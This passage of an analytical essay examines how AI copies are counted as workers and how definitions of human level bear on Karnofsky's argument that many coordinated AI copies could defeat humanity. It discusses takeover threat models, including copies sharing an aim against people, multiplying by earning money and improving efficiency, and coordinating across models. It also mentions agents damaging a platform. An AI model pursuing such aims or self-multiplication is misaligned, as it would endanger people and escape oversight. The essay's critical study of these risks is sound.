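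It would also be wrong to multiply Li and Bye's estimate by 97 starting from today, because their 140 to 700 million already includes chips that will ship in 2027. Starting from the end of 2027 would give 14 to 68 billion full-time equivalents by the end of 2030. To reach that number, manufacturers would need enough memory and electricity, and owners would need customers for several times the hours that all humans work. The calculation gives a fair idea of how much a delay of a year or two matters, but it is a poor forecast for 2030.

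### What a published count should state

Readers could see most of the disagreement between counts if forecasters stated five things alongside each number. The table lists these for Li and Bye's estimate and for the recount based on OpenAI's 46%.

| What to state | Li and Bye's estimate | Recount at 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Anything an agent might be running on | Research tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's staff delegated |
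| Reference human | An employee on a 40-hour week, of unstated skill | A person who would need two to four hours for the task |
| Combining rule | None, since every hour counts the same | Average success rate over the tasks |
| Hours or finished work | Hours | Finished tasks, if agents work at human speed |
| Human help assumed | Unstated | None during the task, but people choose the tasks and judge the results |

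Readers need the list of tasks to know which workforce they can compare the number with. A count based on two-to-four-hour research tasks doesn't measure how many accountants AI could replace. The choice of reference human can determine a result by itself, as the choice between a contractor and an employee did in Epoch AI's office test. Anyone who reports a count should give the combining rule and the lowest result along with the total, so that readers can see whether a good average might conceal a weak result on a gate task.

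Hours and finished work can grow at very different rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks took seven months to double. A count based on use would have risen far faster than the success rate, and neither number alone measures how much research was finished.

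Human help is the easiest thing to leave out of the count, because it seldom appears in the data. Suppose a person needs half an hour to check each attempt at a three-hour task. At a 46% success rate, each success takes 1.1 hours of checking and saves a net 1.9 hours of human work. At 25%, it takes two hours and saves one, and below about 17%, checking takes longer than doing the task by hand. At the 46% rate, checking the work of the 64 to 322 million AI workers in the recount would occupy 23 to 117 million people full time. The upper figure is more than the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

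## Which definition does the argument that AI copies could overpower humanity need?

Labour forecasters count AI copies to find out how much work they could do. Karnofsky counts them to find out who would win a conflict. His Cold Takes essay argues that AI could be dangerous even if it never became much more intelligent than people. The argument has three premises:

1. An AI can do more or less the same intellectual tasks as a person.
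2. Very many copies of that AI can run at once.
3. The copies share an aim that conflicts with human interests, and they work together to achieve it.

Karnofsky concludes that the copies could defeat humanity, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes the shared aim to see what would follow, and leaves why AI might have it to later posts.

Karnofsky uses an analogy to get from the premises to the conclusion. He imagines a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so about a similar number of AI copies. The analogy is also part of his answer to the objection that AI has no body, since the people on the other planet couldn't touch anything here either.

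The analogy depends heavily on the premise about skills. A planet full of people would have the whole range of human abilities, so some people could make up for what others lacked. Copies of one model have much the same gaps, so they resemble that population only if the model has every ability that matters.

The premise about numbers also depends on the copies' skills. Karnofsky's first 300 million copies would have to double four times to approach the world's working-age population of roughly five billion. He expects this growth because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. A model that was bad at business and AI research would not increase its numbers in either way.

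### Large numbers with a missing skill

If human level means an averaged score, the numbers the argument needs are easy to reach. A copy with the invented office worker's skills counts as 5.71 workers, so 300 million copies would count as 1.7 billion people. But each copy would be bad at keeping a project on course for weeks, and a plan to defeat humanity would almost certainly take longer than that. The copies might still manage with more time if they were merely slow at long projects, but if none of them could do such projects well enough, having 300 million of them wouldn't help.

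A missing skill wouldn't always stop the copies, because they could get help. Karnofsky expects that some people would take the AI's side, and a different AI model might supply what the first one lacked. An average of one model's scores doesn't show which skills are missing or whether the copies could get help with them, so it can be far above the human level even when the premise about skills, in the sense the argument needs, is false.

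### Human level on every task

Requiring human level on every task makes the analogy much stronger, because each copy could stand in for a person at any intellectual work. But AI reaches human level on some tasks well before others, so a system that met this standard would already be far better than people at most things. The argument would then be closer to that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers" in areas such as strategy, persuasion and AI research. Karnofsky wanted his argument to work without such abilities.

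He later raised the standard further in an interview for Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), where he asks listeners to suppose that AI will be as capable as the most capable humans but never smarter than a human. These conditions are hard to satisfy together if the list of abilities is long. Few people are even above the median on every ability, so an AI that matched the best person in every field would be more capable than any real person.

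Karnofsky could reply that this only helps his case, because if copies no better than people could win, better copies could too. That is a good reply. Given enough copies and a shared aim, human-level skill at every task would be sufficient for the danger, but it may not be necessary. AI might become dangerous while still failing at tasks unrelated to the danger, such as judging which of two cars in a photograph is bigger. A government that waited for AI to pass every test before taking the argument seriously could wait too long.

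In the same interview, Karnofsky admits that the meaning of "near-human-level" is debatable and "gets messy". He also says he wouldn't be that worried if AI spent a decade slightly below human level, a decade at about that level with some strengths and weaknesses, and a decade slightly above it, because people could adapt. His worry therefore also depends on fast progress, though the claim that copies could win does not.

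### Only the jobs that copies can do

Under an occupation-level definition, the count holds only for the jobs the AI can do. Cold Takes says the several hundred million copies would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one, and the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. The comparison with Intel and Google is fair if the copies can do engineering. The military comparison is much weaker, because someone working remotely couldn't do most soldiers' jobs. If the copies could only write software, they could replace a very large software department, but not a human population of the same size, which can do many other jobs.

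Some critics doubt that so many copies would be broadly useful, even if each were as able as a person. A manager suddenly given a million employees would need to define their jobs and appoint other managers to supervise them. A new drug or machine would still need prototypes, trials and a regulator's approval, which take time however many copies work on the design. Hundreds of millions of copies might therefore have enough work only in a few fields, such as software and some kinds of research.

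Copies could supervise other copies, though, and firms may have had years of practice with weaker AI by then. The doubt also weakens forecasts of economic growth more than it weakens Karnofsky's conclusion, because a takeover might need far fewer than 300 million copies. In that case, it wouldn't matter if most of the 300 million had nothing useful to do.

### Do more copies add ability?

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents mainly adds speed. He argues that it does much less to help them solve harder problems, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

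A simple example shows how that could happen. Suppose there are 100 hard problems. On 30 of them, each attempt by a copy has a 1% chance of success, and on the other 70 it has none. If attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct answer, the expected number of problems solved is:

30 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), where n is the number of copies that try each problem

A hundred copies would solve about 19 problems and a thousand would solve all 30. A million would still solve only 30, because the other 70 require an idea that no copy of this model would produce.

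The evidence on real agents is mixed. Naam points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. That may reflect a shortage of chips for experiments as much as any limit on the agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, argue that teamwork can stop helping as individual models improve. But Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that the benefits of running copies in parallel will become too large to ignore as tasks get longer, provided the copies share what they learn and don't interfere with each other's work. Both could be right, since a long task often has parts that copies can do separately, while a hard problem may depend on one insight.

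Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the point matters while the models themselves keep improving. He also notes that many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Karnofsky doesn't need a million copies to be cleverer than one. He needs them to match a large population of people, whose efforts also bring diminishing returns. Naam's objection does more damage to the idea that copies could multiply through their own research. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky describes a loop in which AI copies make AI twice as efficient, so that the same chips run twice as many copies, which might then double the efficiency again. Suppose each doubling of the number of copies leads to r further doublings through better efficiency. If the owner buys enough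 chips for one doubling, the total number of doublings is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r), if r is below 1

If r is 1 or more, growth continues until something else limits it. With an r of 0.75, one doubling bought by the owner would lead to four in total, which is what Karnofsky's copies need to approach the world's working-age population. Naam tentatively estimates that the present loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. If that means an r of 0.1 to 0.2, the same purchase would lead to only 1.1 to 1.25 doublings in total, and the owner would have to buy nearly all the remaining growth. A model that met Karnofsky's premise about skills might do better than present ones, though Naam expects diminishing returns to persist even when AI does all the research.

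### Copies that want different things

The argument depends on the copies sharing an aim, which no definition of human level can establish because an aim isn't a skill. The aim still affects the count, since people would have to fear only the copies that share it. If a tenth of Karnofsky's 300 million copies turned against humanity and the rest stayed loyal, 30 million copies would face 270 million others as well as all of humanity.

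In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) hopes for something like this. He prefers a world with many AI models that almost everyone can use, where widely spread abilities act as checks and balances, to a world with a single very powerful AI. Karnofsky had already considered this "balance of power" objection in 2022. He replied that such a balance doesn't help if AIs as a group have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome then depends on each side's total numbers and resources. His reply follows from that premise but gives a sceptic no new reason to accept it.

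By 2025 Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic, put more weight on how hard it would be for AIs to coordinate. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would involve coordination, for example between AIs that belong to different companies. He still thinks people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. Some critics add that whatever let AI copies trust one another would probably also help people check on them.

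Coordination is at least partly a skill, and tests in which each system works alone don't measure it. A copy could match a person on every task in such a test and still work badly in a group of millions.

### The lowest of the skills a harm requires

Karnofsky's argument needs AI to have the skills that defeating humanity takes, whatever its other weaknesses. A weakest-link rule can express this if it covers only those skills. If xᵢ is the AI's level on a skill and tᵢ is the level that the harm requires, then:

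rating for a harm = the lowest value of xᵢ ÷ tᵢ among the skills that the harm requires

A rating of 1 or more means that the AI has the skills needed for that harm. Some of the required skill levels could be below human level, if more copies or more time can make up for poor work, and others could be above it, if capable people are defending against the harm. The harm may also require a minimum number of copies, which is a separate condition.

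The invented office worker's ratings vary widely by harm. In the table, each harm is assumed to require the reference human's level on the skills listed.

| Invented harm | Skills required | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding a public consultation with fake letters | Drafting | 10 |
| Damaging a piece of software | Coding and checking facts | 1 |
| A campaign that takes months | All four office skills | 0.1 |

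The copy's average score is 5.71 and its lowest is 0.1 for every harm, so you can't tell from either number which harms it could do. Smith's introduction to Naam's essay mentions a real case, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many OpenAI agents did damage in one field there without meeting any full definition of human level.

### Why people disagree about the list

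Any list of the skills an AI would need to defeat humanity is partly guesswork, because nobody has seen it happen, whereas an employer can list the skills a job requires by watching people do it. There may also be several ways to cause the same harm, and an AI needs the skills for only one of them. Each plan is limited by its weakest required skill, and the rating for the harm is the rating of the highest-rated plan. A missing skill therefore protects people only if every plan needs it. Two people could agree about what an AI can do and still disagree about the danger, because one has thought of a plan that the other hasn't.

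Karnofsky's list of the skills that matter has narrowed. In 2022 it covered anything a person could do working remotely. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, it covered the skills people use to advance science and technology, or at least AI research. In 2025 he proposed judging each field by what would happen if a huge number of new minds entered it. He told 80,000 Hours that a million more scientists would greatly speed up a science, but a million more persuasion experts would change very little, because political campaigns already spend heavily and barely move votes.

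He therefore thinks the risk of AI persuading strangers is overrated, although persuasion is on Bostrom's list. But he does worry about AI companions, and asks what would happen if 1% or 10% of the population were completely loyal to one. Whether persuasion belongs on the list depends partly on whether it means changing a stranger's mind or building a relationship over months.

The list also depends on the harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a takeover by AI, a takeover by the people who control AI, and new destructive technologies as separate challenges. In a takeover by people, the people set the aim and perhaps do the long-term planning, so the AI can lack both abilities as long as it follows their instructions. A new destructive technology might require mainly scientific skill and relatively few copies. A takeover by AI probably has the longest list, since the copies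 would have to plan and coordinate without human direction.

Even for an AI takeover, the skills required depend on what counts as defeat. If the AI has to keep itself running in a world without people, it needs to maintain power stations and factories, which Karnofsky's remote worker couldn't do alone. If it only has to control people who carry on working, it doesn't need most of those physical skills.

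With a list of the skills each harm requires, testers could at least track the weakest one and see how far it was from the level required. The warning might still be short, since one fix to the model would reach every copy. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts that people could rely on them, because in revolutions people go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win. His critics answer that people who saw the threat could also organise quickly.
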